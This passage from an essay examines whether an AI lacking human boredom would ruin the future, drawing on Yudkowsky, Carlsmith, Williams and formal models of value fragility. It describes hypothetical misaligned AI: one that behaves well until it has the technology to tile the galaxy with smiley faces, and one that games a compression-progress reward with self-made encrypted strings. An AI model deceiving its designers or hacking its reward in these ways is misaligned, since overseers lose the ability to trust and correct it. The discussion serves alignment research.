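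His clearest example was the fear of heights. It helps you avoid a fatal fall, but he thinks it is innate, so you would have it even if you grew up somewhere it was useless. Taylor answered that people learn some of their fears, and that curiosity is probably partly innate and partly learned.

They also disagreed about AI. Taylor wasn't worried that an otherwise humanlike AI without boredom would take over, because she thought it would be bad at open-ended tasks. Byrnes thought a designer who cared only about capability would give the AI boredom in its "childhood" and let it fade to nothing as the AI learned more flexible strategies for doing the same job. Taylor agreed that such instincts help most early in life, but she wasn't sure that replacing them would be a serious loss for human values.

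Byrnes has the stronger argument about how boredom works, since a drive can be useful without our having adopted it for that reason. But this doesn't quite establish Yudkowsky's claim that novelty is a terminal value, because someone can find nicotine rewarding and wish they didn't. A terminal value in the sense relevant here must also be something people would still want after thinking about it.

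One way to separate the motives is to apply the formula for total value to the last round. There are no later decisions to improve, so VOI is zero and a purely instrumental explorer takes the best known option. Someone who values novelty terminally gets some of its benefit in *Q*, so they may still prefer something new. Some human exploration does seem to depend on the time left. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment in which people explored more in longer games, and Yudkowsky wondered whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time to use what they discover. But a dying person who asks for a novel they haven't read is hardly doing so to gather information for later decisions.

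Yudkowsky thought human-like boredom was possible in other minds. In a comment on *Value is Fragile*, he rated the probability that an evolved alien species would have it as "medium", compared with "high" for something like pleasure and pain and "low" for a sense of humour. He reasoned that nervous systems commonly get used to things, and that a species might turn this tendency into a value, as humans did. For a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code or careless programming, he rated boredom and humour "low" and pleasure and pain "medium". These were quick judgements, and one reader complained that he gave few arguments for them.

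In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly allow that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth investigating. They would still expect those instincts to differ from human curiosity. Likewise, *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* in *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI that did get bored would not be bored by the same things as a human.

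## What a future without boredom would lose

If an efficient agent need not value novelty, it could create a future without any. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says such a future would lose nearly everything. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values and lacks only boredom. It spends the rest of time, across all the space it can reach, replaying "a single highly optimized experience".

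In the 2011 interview, Yudkowsky described an AI that takes stars apart for raw materials and builds civilizations full of minds having the most exciting experience ever, over and over. He said we would find this moment very worthwhile if it happened once. A reader asked why the AI would choose the most exciting moment and not the happiest or most heroic. Someone answered that it would presumably choose the most valuable moment, judged by every value except novelty. That version is a fairer test, because an AI that cared only about excitement would lack many human values besides boredom.

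*Value is Fragile* describes two similar cases. In one, a mind feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but never does either. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He concludes that losing any one of several values would leave the future worthless, though losing some others would not.

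### Complexity and fragility

*Complexity of value*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, states that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that could specify them would be long. It illustrates their fragility with a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

The claim that human values are complex doesn't imply that losing one of them would destroy most of a future's value, or vice versa. Suppose a thousand unrelated goods each contribute a thousandth of a future's value. That system is complex, but leaving out one good removes only 0.1% of the value. "Happiness multiplied by variety" is a very short rule, yet a future with no variety has no value under it.

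Boredom supports the claim that human values are complex if we can't derive the value of novelty from the other things we value. The claim that human values are fragile also requires that other goods can't make up for the loss of novelty, and that whatever shapes the future would drive novelty close to zero.

When he addressed AI researchers, Yudkowsky relied mainly on the complexity of human values. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) argued that making a superintelligence turn out well is a solvable problem but not a simple one, and recommended that the AI learn human values in detail and inherit them. The paper, a much shorter version of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, cites the philosopher William Frankena, whose list of things worth having for their own sake includes knowledge, friendship, and "adventure and novelty". One reader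 called the target a straw man, saying that hardly anyone still proposed a trivially simple goal for an AI.

A mathematical model helps support the further premises that fragility needs. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The robot can shift resources from attributes missing from its goal to those included in it, so if it settles on a final state, every missing attribute ends up at its minimum. They also prove that the person's utility can fall below any level, provided that the missing attribute can fall far enough and no achievable gains elsewhere could make up for unlimited losses.

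How low a neglected score can fall therefore matters a great deal. Their example is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. If no score can go below zero and total value is the sum of the four, the best result is 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the designers forget diversity, the system reduces it to zero and raises each of the other scores to about 5.8, so the total falls to 17.3 (about 13%). If total value is instead the product of the scores, it falls from 625 to zero.

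The system eliminates diversity in both cases, but this ruins everything only in the second. Yudkowsky's example depends on novelty acting more like something that multiplies the other values than something added to them.

### Does repetition ruin value?

Suppose an excellent experience is worth 1 the first time, and each repeat is worth a fraction *r* of the one before. However many repeats there are, the total can never exceed

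1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.9, the total value of repeating one experience never exceeds 10, while a million different experiences worth only 0.5 each would be worth 500,000 in total. If *r* is exactly 1, a million repeats are worth a million, so the loop is twice as good as the varied future. For a long enough future, any value of *r* below 1 favours variety.

Everyday experience suggests that *r* is below 1, but this is partly because we remember earlier occasions and so enjoy later ones less. An AI could prevent this drop in enjoyment by erasing the memory each time, so Yudkowsky's argument works only if repeats are worth less even when they feel just as good.

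The intuition that repetition makes an experience less valuable is strongest within one life. If a billion people each see the ocean for the first time, few of us would say that only the first few of those experiences were worth having. The intuition also depends on how much time is repeated. A century leaves room to raise a child or keep a promise, which a single second does not. An AI that had kept all our values except novelty would probably repeat a long period, because many of those values take years to realize. It is much less obvious that repeating an excellent century would be worthless than that repeating a single second would be.

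A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, can set *r* to 1, accept the loop, and consider orgasmium better still. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that some real people, including various friends of his, endorse repeating the best experience forever, though he says that he moves in unusual circles. If they would still endorse it on reflection, their ideal future would be almost worthless to Yudkowsky. In an online discussion of the 2011 paper, Tim Tyler said that even his own boredom was purely instrumental, as far as he could manage.

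The philosopher Nick Bostrom is also less dismissive of permanent bliss. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks that at worst, people in a technologically perfect society who run out of other things to do could still be blissfully happy, and he urges readers not to reject that prospect by reflex.

Yudkowsky can reply that most people would still reject the loop on reflection, which is plausible. But then people don't all share the same values about boredom, and an AI that inherited human values would have to deal with the disagreement.

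### Editing boredom out of people

*Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes removing boredom from people or giving them direct control over it. The author argues that boredom was useful while it drove people to make discoveries, but that new technology may eventually add so little to human life that the feeling is no longer worth having. We already avoid people and communities that make us angry, and the author sees editing an emotion as a further step in the same direction. The essay follows this reasoning to a society of identical people living in a perfect environment, and the author admits to feeling some horror at the result.

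One commenter said that existing in a steady state was morally equivalent to death, because creativity was one of his terminal values. He would refuse a technology that gave him the thrill of discovery without any discoveries.

*Against Against Boredom* replies with a simple model. An agent tries to increase *V*, the number of future states it could reach. Its feelings, *R*, depend on the change in *V* plus a constant:

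*R* = Δ*V* + *c*

When *V* stops rising, the agent's feelings depend only on *c*. If *c* is positive, the agent feels endless bliss, and if it is negative, the agent suffers until it finds something better. The author thinks human experience implies a strongly negative *c*, and that this may help us leave a comfortable position that isn't the best available. Editing out boredom raises *c* without changing *V*, so it improves the agent's feelings but not its well-being.

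This is a good answer for anyone who agrees that well-being is more than feeling, but a hedonist would want *c* to be as high as possible. The model also gives little reason to keep boredom once *V* has reached its highest possible value. The person who made the original proposal asked about this case in the comments, and suggested that further growth might one day be too small to justify the lost pleasure. Another commenter thought the proposal was unnecessary because a world with enough interesting things wouldn't bore anyone.

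The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that any such supply would run out. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and finally refuses to take the elixir again. Williams argues that if her character stays the same, everything that could happen and make sense to her has already happened. If her character keeps changing to suit new experiences, it is doubtful that she had reason to hope for the later person's life.

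Williams also considers whether an immortal person could be made content by removing the thoughts that would cause discontent. He objects that boredom can be a correct response to how little a life now offers, and that someone who is never bored may be failing to notice or reflect. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks people can learn something worth knowing from boredom. But if he is right about endless life, the capacity for boredom protects people from an empty future only by eventually making them want to leave it.

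The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that we can enjoy some pleasures, such as good meals, music and prayer, again and again if we leave enough time between them. That makes immortality more attractive, but it also suggests that a good life needs less novelty than Yudkowsky implies. Yudkowsky hopes that the supply of new things will last. He also expects people to grow, so he has to accept Williams's second possibility, that they will change a great deal. If the change is gradual and they welcome it, this seems no worse than growing up.

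### Keeping options open

Our dislike of replaying one experience may come from a more general desire to keep our options open. A LessWrong commenter suggested that such a loop seems catastrophic because it does nothing to maintain your ability to avoid catastrophes. Many human values might also help us keep our options open. If so, an AI wouldn't need an arbitrary rule about boredom, and human values might be simpler and less fragile than they look.

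We can test this by imagining a safe version of the loop. Reliable machines guard the people inside, who keep all their abilities and could leave whenever they liked, but never do. They have every option anyone could want. If their future still seems nearly worthless, we must care about what people do with their options as well as whether they have them. It probably does to most people who share Yudkowsky's intuition, although the freedom to leave makes the loop less disturbing.

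### Why a bonus for novelty is not an easy repair

The obvious fix is to add novelty back into the AI's goals. In a hypothetical example, an agent gets a bonus of 0.5 whenever it changes activity. Its favourite experience is worth 1.00, a recoloured copy 0.99, and an entirely new activity 0.7.

| What the agent does | Average score per round |
|---|---|
| Repeats its favourite experience | 1.00 |
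| Alternates the favourite with the recoloured copy | 0.995 + 0.5 = 1.495 |
| Moves to a new activity each time | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |

The bonus stops the agent from repeating one experience exactly, but alternating between two nearly identical ones still scores higher than doing anything new. Restricting the bonus to things the agent has never done before doesn't help much, because the agent can use a new shade each time and score 1.49.

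Suppose instead that the agent earns the bonus only when it learns something. Once it has learned all it can from the colours, alternating is worth only 0.995, so the agent chooses the new activity. This is closer to what Yudkowsky means by novelty, but the agent could still keep earning the bonus by memorizing trivia, such as an endless series of random numbers.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in response to Schmidhuber at the 2009 Singularity Summit, an AI conference. Schmidhuber expected that an AI maximizing its compression progress would take up science and art. Yudkowsky said the AI could instead build a device that encrypts a long, regular string of digits and later reveals the key. The string would look like noise until the AI got the key, and would then compress to almost nothing. The AI could repeat this with new keys forever, making enormous progress by Schmidhuber's measure without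 learning anything interesting.

Even with the right definition, we would still have to choose the size of the bonus. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses when maximizing a simplified substitute for what we value is harmful, and objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only substitutes that leave something out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, therefore studied an AI whose objective includes everything people care about but trades those things off differently. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's AI includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the AI gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many cheap meals as possible.

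They prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, an AI of this kind could drive human value down to a given level exactly when some efficient outcome is that bad. An efficient outcome is one where improving any attribute would make another worse. So an AI could value novelty and still provide far too little or far too much of it. But Cross and colleagues show only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. In another result, the AI agrees with people almost everywhere but puts a thin spike of false value on the worst possible state. They acknowledge that this isn't a particularly natural goal.

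### How hard the AI optimizes

Carlsmith gives the usual argument for fragility in terms of extreme optimization. Two slightly different goals may lead to similar actions among familiar options. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger space, where the best option for one goal may be no better than a random option for the other. Pleasure and variety fit this pattern. People who pursue pleasure usually get some variety too, because their pleasures fade with repetition, but an AI that can redesign minds could remove the fading and keep the pleasure.

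Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that an AI's values must be exactly right. An AI that wants at least one paperclip is very different from one that wants as many as possible. Another AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small share of the available resources, and care enough about people to leave them the rest. He also worries that the paperclip example makes fragility look too obvious, since paperclips are nothing like human values. It is less clear what would happen with an AI that had slightly odd ideas of being helpful and honest. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are a special kind of small difference because each removes an entire value, whereas an AI that learned imperfectly might end up with a slightly wrong version of boredom.

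Some designs would limit optimization directly. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best. If the worst loops are rare among the good options, it will usually avoid them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers would be unwise to impose a strict utility function on an AI that had learned a complex set of values, because maximizing one thing would encourage it to exploit loopholes. The paper also argues that working through every option for a realistic goal is physically impossible, but an AI wouldn't have to be a perfect maximizer to find a loop that it strongly preferred.

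Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He agrees that strange motivations would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals of its own and optimized for them extremely hard, and that even minor flaws in its motivations might matter. But he says that we don't need to build such systems, and that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, especially at intermediate levels of ability.

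The strongest reason to doubt that leaving boredom out of an AI would ruin the future is that an assistant with no taste for novelty can still help people who have one. This requires the AI to keep following instructions as it becomes more capable, and much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Yudkowsky is about whether it would. The people giving the instructions would also have to want a varied future, and Carlsmith's hedonist friends might not.

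Forethought's Better Futures series argues that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to reach the best ones. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper in the series, adds that people may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people design them. Yudkowsky could agree, since he also thinks that valuable things appear when someone who values them works to create them. He worries that an AI without the right values would do the designing.

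### Learning values from people

Modern AI systems learn their values from enormous amounts of human writing and from people's judgements of their answers, not from a hand-written list, so nobody has to remember to include boredom. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this objection to Carlsmith, saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, seemed to understand human values and could explain why turning the galaxy into paperclips would be bad. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's grasp of ordinary moral judgements was evidence that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested.

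Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want. Getting an AI to understand human values is different from getting it to share them. A chatbot can explain why an endless loop would be terrible, just as an atheist can explain what a religion forbids. But part of Barnett's point was that if a model can judge outcomes much as people do, developers can use those judgements to train or check another AI, which they couldn't do with knowledge hidden inside a machine.

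Yudkowsky's older examples already included machines that learn their values. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he criticized computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to have machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to base a more intelligent machine's values on that recognition. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that any society able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that smiley faces wouldn't fool. An essay in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) gives a version of this example in which the AI makes real people smile at first, so its designers think the method works, and it switches to smiley faces only once it has the technology.

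Hibbard was right about recognition, since current models can easily tell a happy person from a drawing of one. The delayed version is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the AI has come to want, and AIs that want different things can all behave well in familiar situations. A lack of boredom may be especially easy to miss, because if people judge answers one at a time, a system that gives everyone the same excellent answer can score very well. Repetition could count against it only if its training included long stretches of activity.

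Another reference page, *Complexity of value*, gives a reason to expect trouble in new situations. An AI that learns to find the truth about many problems may learn a general method that works on others, because truth-finding has a simple core. If value has no such core, learning to act well in three kinds of situation may not help with a fourth.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training a system on several partial measures of what people want and then checking it on measures it hasn't seen. To apply this to boredom, researchers could train an AI on judgements about happiness, friendship and achievement, leave out all judgements about repetition, and then give it a long project in which repeating one success earned the highest score. If it chose variety anyway, that would be some evidence that it had learned more of human value than the training measured. Asking it whether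 repeating the success was a good idea would be a much weaker test, because it could know the right answer and still choose to repeat it.
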